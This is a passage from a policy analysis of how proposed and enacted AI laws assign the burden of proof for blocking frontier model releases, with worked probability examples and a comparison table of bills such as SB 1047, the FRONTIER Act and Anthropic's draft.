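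Under each rule, any remaining doubt counts against whoever has the burden of proof. The first rule has a 70% chance of blocking a nearly harmless model, and the second has a 30% chance of allowing the release of a dangerous one. Releasing a dangerous model is the less likely mistake here, but it may be much worse.

The burden of proof also affects who has a reason to seek better evidence. Suppose a laboratory trial would give either a reassuring result, which is ten times as likely if the model is nearly harmless as if it is dangerous, or an alarming result, for which the reverse is true. A reassuring result would raise confidence that the model is nearly harmless from 70% to about 96%, enough to satisfy the first rule. An alarming result would raise the chance that it is dangerous from 30% to about 81%, enough for the government to win under the second. The developer has a commercial reason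 to run the trial under the first rule. Under the second, it can already sell the model and the trial could only hurt sales, so the government would have to pay for the trial or require it.

Requiring the danger to be imminent makes the government's task harder still. If an attack takes a year to prepare, a court might find that the danger is not imminent even when everybody agrees that the model would help the attackers. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model that can already give attackers serious help arguably poses a present risk, even if nobody has begun to plan an attack.

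The result also depends on whether the government must show that the model *is* dangerous or only that it poses a risk. Averaged over the possibilities that it is dangerous and that it is not, the model in the example adds about a 0.3% chance of an attack each year. A court could call that a "material" risk under the FRONTIER Act, or an "unreasonable" one under SB 1047, without knowing whether the model is dangerous. The secretary of commerce might suspend this model for 45 days under the FRONTIER Act, but it would probably stay on sale under Anthropic's draft, even though both bills put the burden of proof on the government and use the same figures for deaths and damage.

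### Whose judgement decides

In practice, people would disagree about the 30% and the one in 100. An official who blocked the model would be relying on contested judgement, and might use it to punish a company or protect a competitor. AI companies have some reason to worry about this. In the summer of 2026, the government used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". This helps to explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to decide. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

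The reply is that companies also rely on contested judgement when they release a model. METR and Anthropic have disagreed about whether the evidence supported one of Anthropic's risk ratings, and OpenAI's leaders decide for themselves whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. Companies earn money if they decide that a model is safe enough to release. An order under the FRONTIER Act would come with written reasons, an expiry date and a chance to appeal, whereas people exposed to a company's decision to release a model have no comparable right to challenge it.

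This reply shows that leaving decisions to companies doesn't avoid the problem, but not that officials would decide better. Officials may also fail to act. Rubio-Licht argues that evaluations are symbolic unless developers must fix or withhold models that fail them, but notes that the Trump administration doubts the dangers the industry describes. A secretary of commerce who shared those doubts might never use the power to block a model. If developers had to obtain approval first, an agency's inaction would delay models instead of letting them through, though an agency that doubted the dangers could approve them all.

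The laws and proposals compare as follows.

| Law or proposal | Who must show what | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive | Who can block deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, final text** (vetoed 2024) | The state must prove a violation in court | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer decides first; a court can overrule it | A court, if the attorney general sues |
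| **SB 53** (in force) | The developer must disclose its risk assessments, but need not show safety | The developer's own framework | Release can go ahead unless the framework forbids it | Nobody |
| **RAISE Act** (in force from January 2027) | As under SB 53 | The developer's own framework, subject to state rules | As under SB 53 | Nobody; the final amendments removed the ban |
| **EU Code of Practice** (voluntary, alongside the binding AI Act) | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable | The developer's own criteria, with a safety margin | Doubt should count against release | The developer must hold the model back; the Commission can act under the AI Act |
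| **Hawley-Blumenthal bill** (not passed) | The developer must submit to testing | No pass mark | Release can go ahead | The law bars developers who refuse to take part |
| **FRONTIER Act** (in committee) | The secretary of commerce must justify an order | Adequate evidence of a present or impending catastrophic risk | The secretary may suspend the model for up to 45 days | The secretary of commerce |
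| **Anthropic's draft** (October 2026, under revision) | The Department of Commerce must persuade a court | Foreseeable and imminent risk | Release can go ahead | A federal court |
| **Amodei's principles** (an outline) | The developer must assess risks and admit outside evaluators | Reasonable care, for liability | The waiting period on AI research applies anyway | An agency could extend the waiting period |
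| **Sanders-Casar bill** (not passed) | No showing of safety lifts the ban; a regulator would review other advanced AI | Whether the system counts as superintelligent | The pause continues until the regulator is ready | The law itself, then the regulator |
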